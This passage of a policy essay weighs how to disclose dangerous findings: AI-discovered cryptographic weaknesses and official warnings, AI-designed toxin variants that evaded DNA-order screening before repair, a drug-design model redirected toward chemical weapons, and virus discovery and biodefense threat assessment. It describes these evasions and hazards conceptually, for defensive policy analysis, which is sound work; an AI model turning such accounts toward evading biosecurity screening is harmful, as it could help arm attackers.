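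Knodel finds it ironic that people took the formation of a group meant to give calm advice as evidence of catastrophe. Their suspicion wasn't foolish, because the group did have an unpublished result to discuss, although that result, the lattice work, turned out to be harmless in practice. If the group had already existed for a year and issued a few dull statements, people could have inferred much less from its next announcement.

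The NSA officially advised operators of the most sensitive government systems to find and remove several older methods, and some experts tried to infer from this advice which methods the discoveries affected. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance doesn't describe those methods as broken and that none of them is currently approved for such systems, so the inference may be wrong. An attacker with plenty of computing power loses little by following several wrong guesses, but a hospital that replaces the wrong equipment first has wasted its budget for the year.

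### Warning people without helping attackers

A repair normally reveals information about the flaw it fixes. Glasswing's patches, for example, showed which lines of code had changed. But an organization that switches to post-quantum standards reveals nothing about the new weaknesses, because governments had for years been telling everyone to adopt those standards to protect against quantum computers. In theory, officials could have asked organizations to switch faster without mentioning AI.

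They had already tried something similar. The June order cited the threat from quantum computers, but many organizations were still in no hurry. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, said in December that some people saw the UK's deadlines as optional because a quantum computer capable of breaking encryption "may never turn up", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Citing a real discovery answers that objection much better, but it also reveals to attackers that there is something to find.

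Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much the warning speeds up the repair. Suppose that without a warning, a hostile party has a 20% chance of getting a usable attack and a given system has a 30% chance of switching in time. The risk to that system is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. A warning that doubles the hostile party's chance to 40% lowers the risk only if the system's chance of switching in time rises above 65%. At 80%, the risk falls to 8%. The warning doubles the risk to messages that somebody has already recorded, because switching can't protect them.

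With these invented numbers, a frightening announcement that only slightly sped up the response would have been worse than no announcement. This suggests that a warning should be followed by a serious effort to help people act on it.

The NSA's notice on December 2 described the discoveries, together with quantum computers, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But on the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements.

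The two statements, both signed by the NSA, are compatible on a close reading. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and the stronger wording was for people who run classified and military networks, whose secrets may have to be kept for decades. However, most people don't read two government notices side by side.

The British message was also mixed at first. The NCSC put "urgent action" in its headline on December 2, while its chief executive recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Whitehouse was clearer the next day. He called the discovery new and valid, but said there was no immediate threat, that he didn't expect criminals to be able to use it, and that people needn't worry about their bank accounts. He also said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the UK's internet traffic. If the first announcement had included that figure, it might have calmed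 more people than any change in wording.

Investors had to guess, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement on December 5 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. On December 3, according to a report that Tsai quotes, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to a newer and more secure type of address. The owners may have had other reasons, but moving coins to a more secure address is a useful reaction to a warning, and it didn't require any technical details.

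Several organizations also moved their deadlines. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) gives the date for Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic.

| Who is switching | Earlier target | Target in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
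| Cloudflare | 2029 | 2027 |
| The UK's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Unchanged |
| Users of NIST's older standards | NIST's existing timetable | A faster timetable, which NIST has promised but not published |

Large technology companies can move quickly because they control their own software and employ people who understand it. The dates are little guide to how quickly water companies and local hospitals can move, since they have neither advantage.

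### Who should know what

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that testing must continue because a cryptographic method earns trust only by surviving many attempts to break it. She supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing research. Other countries and laboratories can make the same discoveries, so a pause by honest researchers would mainly give dishonest ones more time. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their joint statement and add that finding weaknesses before releasing a model gives defenders time to act.

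Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have an interest in defending their own research. HAWK is nevertheless strong evidence for their view. If the search had come ten years later, the scheme might have been in millions of devices. The argument is weaker for methods already in use, because a search that finds a weakness in them creates a hazard that lasts until everyone has switched. The companies' new safeguards could also hinder the open testing that Goldwasser wants if their models start refusing to help independent cryptographers look for weaknesses.

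Knodel wrote on December 3 that everyone should wait for proper disclosure instead of "breathless commentary", and that journalists and policymakers should turn to independent cryptographers, standards bodies and established channels for reporting vulnerabilities. This worked for the lattice results. Reviewers saw them privately, Anthropic published them, and within a day the public had an informed opinion that there was no practical break.

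Waiting worked less well for the withheld weaknesses. Someone who ignored the rumors and waited for the reviewers on November 30 would have received an accurate and reassuring answer about a different discovery. Waiting is good advice when an explanation will eventually come, but here the companies don't intend to publish their methods, and nobody has said when users will learn which systems are affected.

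Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues against so much secrecy. He understands that the cryptographers who know the details have sworn not to reveal them, and that they risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they talk. This left the public to depend on hints, and on the NSA, which many cryptographers don't trust. NIST is responsible for civilian standards, but its short statement of December 3 named no algorithms. The statement expressed confidence in the new standards, though Soghoian noticed that this seemed to refer only to the lattice research. Two days later, the joint statement confirmed that the withheld weaknesses don't affect those standards either.

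He worries mainly about a rushed, expensive upgrade. Before the year 2000, organizations had years to find and test the programs that would mishandle the new date. A hurried replacement of cryptography could take important systems offline, and an outage at a hospital can do harm even if no attack ever comes.

Most users lose little from the secrecy, because the remedy is to install updates and switch to the post-quantum standards whichever method is weak. The details matter more to an organization that can't replace everything at once and needs to know what to replace first, or which older method is the safest stopgap. Officials could help such organizations by privately briefing the suppliers of equipment that is slow to replace, though anyone they brief could leak the finding. The details also matter to anyone who has to decide whether secrets sent years ago are still safe, such as a lawyer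 or a human rights group.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can say. If it did, it denied everyone else years to plan an orderly replacement. He thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, no formal review is required for the flaws that take longest to repair and so need the earliest warning.

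### What two discoveries imply about a third

Two laboratories found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could presumably do the same. The likelihood depends on how many others have tried. If *n* laboratories have looked and *k* have succeeded, the next one's chance is about (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2) by a standard rule of thumb. If only Anthropic and OpenAI have looked, the estimate is 75%. If four similar laboratories also looked and found nothing, it is about 38%. Nobody has published how many laboratories have looked, and one that failed has little reason to announce it.

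The two companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, which also matters because the overlap can be used to estimate how many weaknesses there are in total. If one company finds *a* weaknesses, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

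Suppose each company found four weaknesses. If three are on both lists, the estimated total is about five, and the companies have found nearly all of them. A third laboratory would probably rediscover the same ones. If only one is on both lists, the estimated total is 16, of which the companies have found seven. A third laboratory would then probably find something that nobody has reported. Similar models tend to find similar weaknesses, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. Both companies reported to the US government, so it presumably knows the overlap and should take it into account when deciding how fast to tell people to move.

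The time available may be short. In June Anthropic predicted that many rivals would match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. If rivals take about as long to match the unreleased models, counting from the December announcement, a third laboratory could have the capability between June and December 2027. It could be earlier, because the discoveries came before the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own cryptography by about then, but the UK's highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030, which could leave them exposed for three years or more.

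A hostile intelligence service that had found the weaknesses before the two companies did would also keep quiet, as the British did in 1917, and might already be reading the messages it has recorded. Studies of rediscovery in software mostly count flaws that somebody reported. The same bias applies here, since both known discoveries came to light because the companies chose to tell the government.

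## AI-designed proteins and the repair of DNA-order screening

People designed the cryptographic methods in use and can design replacements, though switching takes years. Nobody can patch a toxin or the human body, but defenders in biology can sometimes repair a checkpoint that most people who want to do harm would have to pass through. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found a weakness in one such checkpoint, the software that companies use to screen DNA orders.

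### What the checkpoint does

Proteins perform most of the functions in living cells, and DNA contains the instructions for making them. A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA for it from a company, which makes and ships it within days. Before filling the order, the company's software compares it with lists of sequences from known toxins and dangerous germs, and sends close matches for further review. Companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a review from July 2026.

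IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls DNA ordering the most promising place to intervene, because an order shows both what someone wants and who wants it. By its count, though, fewer than 50 people worldwide work on the problem full-time. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, points to another advantage: a dangerous design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, unlike a software attack, which never has to leave the computer.

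DNA-order screening checks for resemblance to known sequences, which is a weakness because AI tools can now design proteins that have never existed in nature. Some of these proteins might be harmful without closely resembling anything on the screening lists.

### From a private test to a repair

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing an exercise for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI design tools to generate thousands of altered versions of one toxic protein. They then asked two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the designs through their screening software, and nearly all the designs passed.

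At the workshop, Horvitz showed the result to a White House biosecurity official, who told him he probably didn't want to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). Horvitz then asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle zero-days, and set up a small confidential team that worked in a similar way and included the makers of the screening software. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to tell. Jake Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, reasoned that there was little point in keeping the secret from people who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, but no reason to help anyone else.

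| Date | Step | Who knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | First test, on one protein | Microsoft, two DNA companies and a few officials |
| Within about two weeks | First fix on the major screening platforms | The makers of the software as well |
| Until mid-2024 | Tests on many more proteins, and better fixes | The confidential team |
| About July 2024 | Briefing for the industry's main association | More than 40 companies and organizations |
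| December 2024 | Preprint with many details left out | Everyone |
| October 2025 | Fuller paper in *Science* | Everyone, except for the restricted data |

The public learned of the weakness only after a repair was in use, which is close to the ideal order for a defensive search. However, deciding what to publish took surprisingly long compared with the first fix. Wittmann said on Microsoft's research podcast that the first fix took a week or two and the first paper a month, and that the team then spent a year and a half or more working out what it could safely publish.

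### How well the fix works

For the larger test, the team generated about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The tools caught nearly all the original proteins but performed unevenly on the altered versions. One tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to a *Science* news story that Event Frontier reposted. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fixes greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work.

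The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that the repaired tools detected an average of 97% of altered versions, counting only those that computer predictions marked as likely to keep their function. The widely reported 3% miss rate comes from this figure. Across all the altered versions, the average detection rate was 72%, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

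Suppose this weakness were like the obscure one in the illustrative model, with a 2% chance of unaided discovery, a 10% chance of a leak and a break-even point of 83%. If we treat the detection rate as the chance of repair, a rate of 97% cuts the risk from 2% to about 0.4%, while a rate of 72% raises it to 3.3%. So whether this search made the world safer could depend on whether the versions the tools still miss would function.

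Nobody knows for certain whether the AI-designed proteins would work, because the team worked entirely on computers and never made them. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit them (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025).

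Researchers at NIST and elsewhere avoided this problem by testing harmless proteins as stand-ins. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found that an altered protein could have the right predicted shape and still not work. It concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to escape screening while keeping its activity. Several of the researchers, including Wittmann and Horvitz, had also worked on the original study, and the finding does not rule out occasional successes. Still, it suggests that 97% is closer to the relevant figure than 72%.

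Making a harmful protein in quantity is also hard. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University told the Science Media Centre that getting from an AI-generated sequence to enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that many of the designs might not be feasible. He still thought the risk was serious because AI could make those later steps easier too.

Twist has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and James Diggans, who runs biosecurity there, thinks the number of people trying to misuse DNA orders "may be very close to zero". The referral count is useful evidence of how often people try openly, but it can't include orders that screening missed. Even one determined customer would be too many if the order were for a catastrophic weapon.

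### Who may see the rest

The team's first submission to *Science* failed because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he wanted to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. The advice he had collected didn't help because the experts disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that people could build defenses, while others wanted to withhold anything that might help an attacker.

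The compromise was to publish the paper and give the sensitive material to IBBIS, which decides who may have it. Alexanian describes three tiers. One holds the altered sequences, which would save an attacker the trouble of generating them. Another adds the record of which sequences the screening tools flagged. The last holds the software that produced the sequences. The screening record is a small vulnerability map. The 97% figure in effect assumes that an attacker picks a design at random, but someone with that record could pick one the tools missed.

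Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the application procedure. Applicants state their identity, their affiliation and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. According to Alexanian, the aim is to rule out a few people rather than to make everyone prove a special need. Someone who has a reason for asking and belongs to a recognizable institution, or can explain why they don't, should usually get access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and invites them to respond.

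IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organization will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment, modeled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford, to keep the program running indefinitely. This is a sensible precaution, because an archive of dangerous information can easily outlast a grant to guard it.

People who favor full openness can object that a committee now controls scientists' access to the evidence for a published claim, while those who favor secrecy can object that attackers can still learn from the paper that the weakness existed and that free tools were enough to find it. Alexanian answers both objections by asking how much each piece of information would add to what an attacker could already do. Using that test, the team restored a lot of detail it had left out of the preprint. She also says that protein designers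 found the work more convincing than earlier warnings, many of which contained little data.

Her test seems like the right way to measure the danger of publishing, but the arrangement has limits. IBBIS can't take back a file once an approved reader has copied it, and every approval adds one more person who could leak it. The arrangement probably offers little protection against a state, whose scientists could recreate the withheld material with free tools. It offers more protection against people without those skills.

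### A warning without a repair

In an earlier case, researchers made a similar finding but had nothing to repair. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery firm in North Carolina, normally used AI to look for medicines. Before a conference run by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, its researchers considered how such tools could be misused. According to a presentation by Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the thought experiment turned into "a computational proof". In less than six hours, the firm's model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the criteria for a chemical weapon. Some were known weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic.

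The researchers stopped the experiment, made none of the molecules and kept the results "under lock and key", according to *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. But in March 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described in a scientific journal what the model had done, to warn a field that was used to thinking of its tools as ways to make medicines.

The obvious objection is that the announcement was itself an idea hazard. The firm restricted access to the data but published the idea, which may have been more dangerous than the list of molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model. That hazard doesn't depend on whether the molecules were as toxic as predicted, which nobody tested.

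In the firm's defense, the idea was fairly easy to think of. The conference existed to discuss this sort of misuse, and a state with a chemical weapons program would presumably have thought of it already. Most of those who had not were well-meaning developers of similar tools, and a private warning could have reached only a few of them. Lone actors may also have learned something, but they would still have had to make the chemicals.

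The larger difference from the Microsoft project is that the firm had no obvious group of companies to approach and no single piece of software to fix. If it had waited for a repair, it might never have published. It could only offer a warning, and the benefit depended on how other people responded.

### Testing the repair again

Diggans wants someone to repeat the screening study about every six months, because the design tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out. In July 2026 much of the original team published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which tested the four repaired tools on the designs in a harder-to-recognize form. Two tools performed well without changes. The third missed too many dangerous designs and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but other versions of both performed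 better.

That is fairly good news, with two reservations. The people who ran the test include makers of the tools, and they reused designs from the first study that at least three of the four tools had already caught, rather than generating new ones with newer AI. So the results show that the repair works against a more determined customer using those old designs. They provide little evidence about the 3% that the tools missed before, or about what the AI tools of 2026 can produce.

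The researchers expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve. The long-term remedy is software that predicts what a protein would do, whatever it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity*, published in May 2026, argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical constraints that a model can learn, and proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case. Nobody had a version ready for use by July. IBBIS also holds the sensitive data from the follow-up, so the access arrangement already covers more than the paper it was designed for.

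Others want to apply the same approach more widely. In January 2026, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposed tiers of access to the design tools themselves, based on each tool's risk. In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins proposed restricting the riskiest biological data, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported. Some developers already exclude data on viruses from their models' training, but if the data stays on the web, anyone can take the finished model and train it further on that data.

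Wittmann is skeptical of relying on controls inside the models. The same design tool can be used for medicine or for harm, and he says that "there is no bad protein", so developers can't simply block a model from making bad ones. He would rather add defenses throughout the process of turning a design into a product. Managed access could still slow down newcomers, but developers can't recall the free tools that the Microsoft team used.

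### Why this weakness could be repaired

The team had to improve the screening software, but didn't have to change any toxin or AI model. Only a few organizations make this software, and when one of them updates its product, every DNA company that uses it can benefit. Microsoft's fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, by contrast, had to reach millions of separate computers. Customers ordering DNA also don't normally see the screening software, so the repair reveals less than a public patch does.

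The companies also wanted the same thing. Members of the industry association compete for customers, but none gains when another fails to stop a dangerous order, and a disaster would hurt them all. No member had a reason to keep the weakness secret for its own use, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw. Diggans says members were grateful to hear of the problem and a solution together, and comforted that the team had kept the problem quiet until then.

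The repair helps only when DNA orders are screened. Some sellers don't screen at all, but this gap existed before AI and the finding didn't make it worse. A 2024 US government framework would steer federal research money to DNA companies that screen, but by October 2025 officials were rewriting it. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA in-house. US guidance encourages the makers of those machines to check their customers, as AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes, but a check at the time of sale can't show what the buyer will make later. Software inside the machine could screen what the buyer makes, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes software that could do this while keeping both the orders and the list of dangerous sequences private.

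## Virus discovery and biological threat assessment

DNA-order screening relies on lists of known dangers. Governments have funded two kinds of search that would add to these lists. In virus discovery, researchers collect unknown viruses from animals and try to work out which could spread among people. In threat assessment, defense and intelligence agencies build or test a possible weapon to learn how well their defenses would work. Findings from either can stay dangerous for years, because a vaccine takes time to test, make and distribute, and nobody has managed to make one for some viruses.

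### DEEP VZN

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, short for Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses, a project to find viruses that people could catch from animals. PATH's *USAID announces new five-year project to detect unknown viruses with pandemic potential* (2021) gives the budget as about $125 million over five years. Washington State University was to lead the work and train teams in 12 countries. According to the University of Washington, a partner, the scientists hoped to collect over 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife. They would then study any new viruses to judge which could infect people.

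The project ended before any fieldwork began. In December 2021, two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised the head of USAID to shut it down, as BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite* later revealed. She ordered a review instead. Senator James Risch says he held up the project's funding, and Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that about 10% of the total was allocated. In June 2023, USAID decided to end the project, and the public learned of the decision that September.

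USAID said only that the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Critics had worried about infected researchers and laboratory accidents as well as dangerous knowledge, so it isn't clear which argument persuaded the agency.

Supporters of virus discovery hope that finding a dangerous virus before anyone catches it will let scientists start on a vaccine sooner. They also want surveillance in places where viruses pass from animals to people, so that local people can avoid the riskiest contact with animals. DEEP VZN's predecessor, PREDICT, ran from 2009 to 2020 and identified 1,173 viruses, 958 of them new to science.

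GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024), a report from the office that audits federal programs for Congress, gives examples of practical benefits. PREDICT found that bats, rodents and shrews were especially likely to shed one family of viruses, and its staff worked with local officials to change how people behaved around bats. In Bangladesh, field researchers designed bamboo screens to keep bats away from palm sap collected for food, lowering the risk of a deadly infection.

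Neither measure required anyone to identify which virus could cause a pandemic. A bamboo screen keeps out every virus the bats carry, including unknown ones. A program could therefore keep these benefits without the riskiest step, ranking new viruses by how well they might spread among people.

### Esvelt's case against a list

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, criticized that step in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021), his testimony to a House subcommittee two months after the launch. He argued that any virus capable of causing a pandemic is a weapon of mass destruction, and that scientists who publicly identify such a virus give the weapon to everyone who knows how to make viruses.

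He estimated that about 5,000 people could do it. More than two million people had earned doctorates in relevant fields over the previous 30 years, and he assumed that one in twenty had the right kind of training and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough. These fractions are guesses, but even if each were one in fifty, about 800 people could do it.

Few of these people would want to. If one person in a million belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, a group of 5,000 has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one. If the figure is one in 10,000, the chance is about 39%. Esvelt's argument therefore depends heavily on this proportion, which nobody knows, and on whether extremist groups or hostile governments could recruit the skilled people they lack. He expects the number of skilled people to keep growing.

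Vaccines would probably come too late to help. In a 2022 paper for GCSP, a security-policy center in Geneva, Esvelt warns that viruses can spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines or antiviral drugs.

Esvelt rejects the common argument that defenders should do this research first because hostile parties will do it eventually. He thinks that argument may have held for the atomic bomb. Terrorists and small states generally can't do basic science on this scale, and leading scientists had already spent well over $100 million looking for pandemic viruses without finding a truly credible threat. Large states could do it, but a pandemic would kill their own people too. Even a delay of some years would give everyone time to build defenses.

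His claim about large states is the weakest part. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program worked extensively on genetically engineered pathogens, even though its leaders presumably understood that diseases cross borders.

In the illustrative model, publishing a finding that has a 2% chance of unaided discovery reduces risk only if the chance of repair is above 98%, which is far higher than any vaccine program achieves.

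He wants the government to stop funding experiments that make it more certain that a particular virus could cause a pandemic. He says these make up considerably less than 1% of virology, and that the money could go to early warning. He also proposes a treaty against them, like the bans on nuclear tests. Without a common rule, the unilateralist's curse applies, since one optimistic laboratory could run the decisive experiment and publish the results.

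Esvelt also offers a way to decide without settling every dispute. He asks whether prediction would be worth giving thousands of people access to dozens of pandemic viruses, even if it worked perfectly, caused no accidents and prevented every natural pandemic. He expects most people to hesitate. But by his count, five pandemics since 1889 have each killed more than a million people, so someone who thinks deliberate misuse is very unlikely could reasonably say yes.

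### Can anyone predict which viruses are dangerous?

The more accurate a list of potential pandemic viruses is, the more dangerous it is, but accuracy is hard to achieve because so few viruses qualify. Esvelt thinks there are millions of viruses in nature, of which probably a few hundred could cause a pandemic. Suppose there are one million, 300 of them dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would flag about 10,270 viruses, of which only 270 would be dangerous.

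| | Dangerous viruses on the list | Harmless viruses on the list | Share that is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After one test | 270 | About 10,000 | 2.6% |
| After a second, independent test | 243 | About 100 | 71% |

The first list is nearly useless to an attacker, who would have to try dozens of viruses to find a dangerous one, while the second would be extremely useful. This supports Esvelt's choice of target, because the confirming tests create most of the hazard and collecting viruses creates much less.

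The record so far suggests that field research is poor at predicting which viruses will infect people. PREDICT took more than half a million samples, yet only one of the new viruses it found is known to cause disease in people, and the researchers found that one while helping to investigate a human outbreak. One expert told GAO that field research had never predicted which viruses would pass to people. Other experts said forecasts of where outbreaks will happen are improving.

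Virus discovery has had at least one success. In 2016, less than four years before COVID-19, a group that included federally funded researchers warned that SARS-like viruses in bats could cause another outbreak. Because the warning covered a whole group of viruses, it helps people who plan research more than it helps someone choosing a weapon.

Defenders also need a much more complete list than attackers do. Suppose a list correctly identifies 30 of the 300 dangerous viruses. An attacker needs only one of those 30. But if all 300 are equally likely to cause the next natural pandemic, the list has only a 10% chance of including the virus that does.

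### Did earlier lists speed up any vaccine?

There is little sign that finding viruses before they cause outbreaks has helped produce vaccines or drugs. Of about 250 viruses known to infect people, scientists isolated only eleven in animals or insects before the viruses caused clusters of human cases. Three of the eleven later caused major outbreaks. By 2024, two of those three still had no licensed vaccine for people, and doctors were using vaccines developed for smallpox against the third. Four major public bodies publish lists of the diseases that most need vaccines or drugs, and this century's systematic searches of wildlife had not added any new viruses to those lists.

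Experts told GAO that work on a key viral protein during the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 helped scientists develop the COVID-19 vaccine quickly. SARS had already infected people, so this is better evidence for studying human diseases than for ranking animal viruses.

According to Esvelt, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, and testing and production took most of the following year. An earlier warning would have shortened the testing only if someone had been willing to run trials against a disease that had not yet infected anyone. Developers can test a prototype vaccine for a whole family of viruses in advance, but they can usually do so using a member of the family that already infects people.

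Vaccine developers also have a backlog. By 2024, regulators had approved no human vaccine against any virus in 10 of the 26 families that infect people. Additional findings are of little use while so many older ones are waiting, as with Anthropic's reports to open-source projects.

A much larger search might do better, but DEEP VZN planned to take perhaps 60% more samples than PREDICT, which doesn't look like enough to change the result.

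### Building threats in order to study them

On September 4, 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects that had gone further than paper studies.

| Project | Sponsor | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Reproduce a modified bacterium that Russian scientists had made, to see whether the American vaccine still worked |
| Clear Vision | CIA | Rebuild and test a small Soviet-designed bomb |
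| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Find out whether someone could set up a production plant with ordinary commercial equipment |

These were reasonable things for a defender to want to know. If the vaccine failed against the Russian bacterium, for example, the country would need a new one.

In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker asked whether research to assess biological threats might do more harm than the threats themselves. He wrote just after President Bush had ordered a national assessment of new biological threats every two years. Tucker doubted that such work could anticipate an enemy's choices, because analysts tend to assume that an enemy would approach a technical problem as they would. He also warned that, because the terrorist efforts then known were crude, researchers might create better weapons than terrorists could have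 invented and then lose control of them.

Tucker made an exception for germs that another country had already modified. He thought the government might occasionally need to test its drugs and vaccines against those, with the president's approval. This distinction fits the illustrative model. If a hostile state already has the weapon, *p* is effectively 1 for that state and it learns little from the study, though a leak could still arm somebody else. If nobody has built the weapon, *p* may be close to zero, and the study creates nearly all the risk.

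Gerald Parker, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, said that the government's new research center would make germs more dangerous only if it had validated information that somebody else might have done so, not just to answer "what-if" questions. That is close to Tucker's rule, but other countries could not check whether the center followed it.

The difficulty comes partly from the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. It lets countries keep germs for protective purposes, so whether a project is legal can depend on its intent, which outsiders can't see. The treaty makes no such exception for weapons that deliver the germs, and several legal scholars thought that rebuilding the Soviet bomb violated it. The Bush administration replied that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Its case was weaker because the United States had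 left the projects out of its annual declarations to the treaty's other members. Tucker pointed out that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation for doing the same thing.

Tucker feared that rivals would respond with their own research, which might begin as defense and later become a weapons program. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* likewise concludes that threat assessment makes attacks more likely, by weakening the international norm against spreading disease. Tucker didn't name a country that had responded with its own research, and a government that had would be unlikely to announce it, so nobody knows how large this effect is. In the model, it would raise *p*, because a suspicious rival starts searching too.

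Keeping projects secret makes the suspicion worse, but being open about them can leak the findings. As a compromise, Tucker proposed declaring every project, including the classified ones, but leaving out the technical details. He also wanted joint studies with allies, though these would reassure allies more than rivals. Because each agency was reviewing its own projects, he proposed that a board drawn from several departments check that they obeyed the treaty.

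### The anthrax letters

Tucker thought that trusted insiders were a greater danger than burglars. Soon after September 11, 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and sickened 17. The case was still open when Tucker wrote, but the quality of the spores pointed to someone with experience in biodefense.

The Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had planned and carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

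Outside reviewers have questioned parts of the FBI's case against Bruce Ivins over the 2001 anthrax mailings. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that the spores were genetically similar to those in a flask at Ivins's laboratory, as the FBI had said, but that investigators hadn't definitively explored other explanations. Congress's auditors later criticized the genetic testing too. According to Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014), an FBI team had recommended experiments to check whether the mutations used to trace the spores could have arisen elsewhere, but nobody ran them. A joint investigation by journalists found evidence that conflicted with the government's case, though ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* says it doesn't exonerate him. The FBI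 says it never relied on the science alone to reach its conclusion.

If the FBI is right, the deadliest known leak from American biodefense, the 2001 anthrax letters, came from one employee with legitimate access, Bruce Ivins. The attack apparently didn't involve a novel weapon or a vulnerability map. Ivins worked mainly on vaccines, so ordinary defensive research would have given him the skill and the material. Threat assessment would give people in his position access to more dangerous knowledge and materials.

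The government's response increased the number of such people. The government's funding request for civilian biodefense rose from $414 million in 2001 to about $7.6 billion for 2005, and by June 2004 more than 11,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous germs and toxins. Background checks reduce the risk, but Tucker noted that the CIA and the FBI had failed to notice spies among their vetted staff.

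### The al-Qaeda memo

Public warnings about biological weapons can also draw the interest of people who had never considered using them. After the American invasion of Afghanistan, a journalist in Kabul bought two computers that reportedly came from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message dated April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organization. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes him as writing that al-Qaeda had not thought about such weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make.

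He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how little anthrax an attack on Washington would take.

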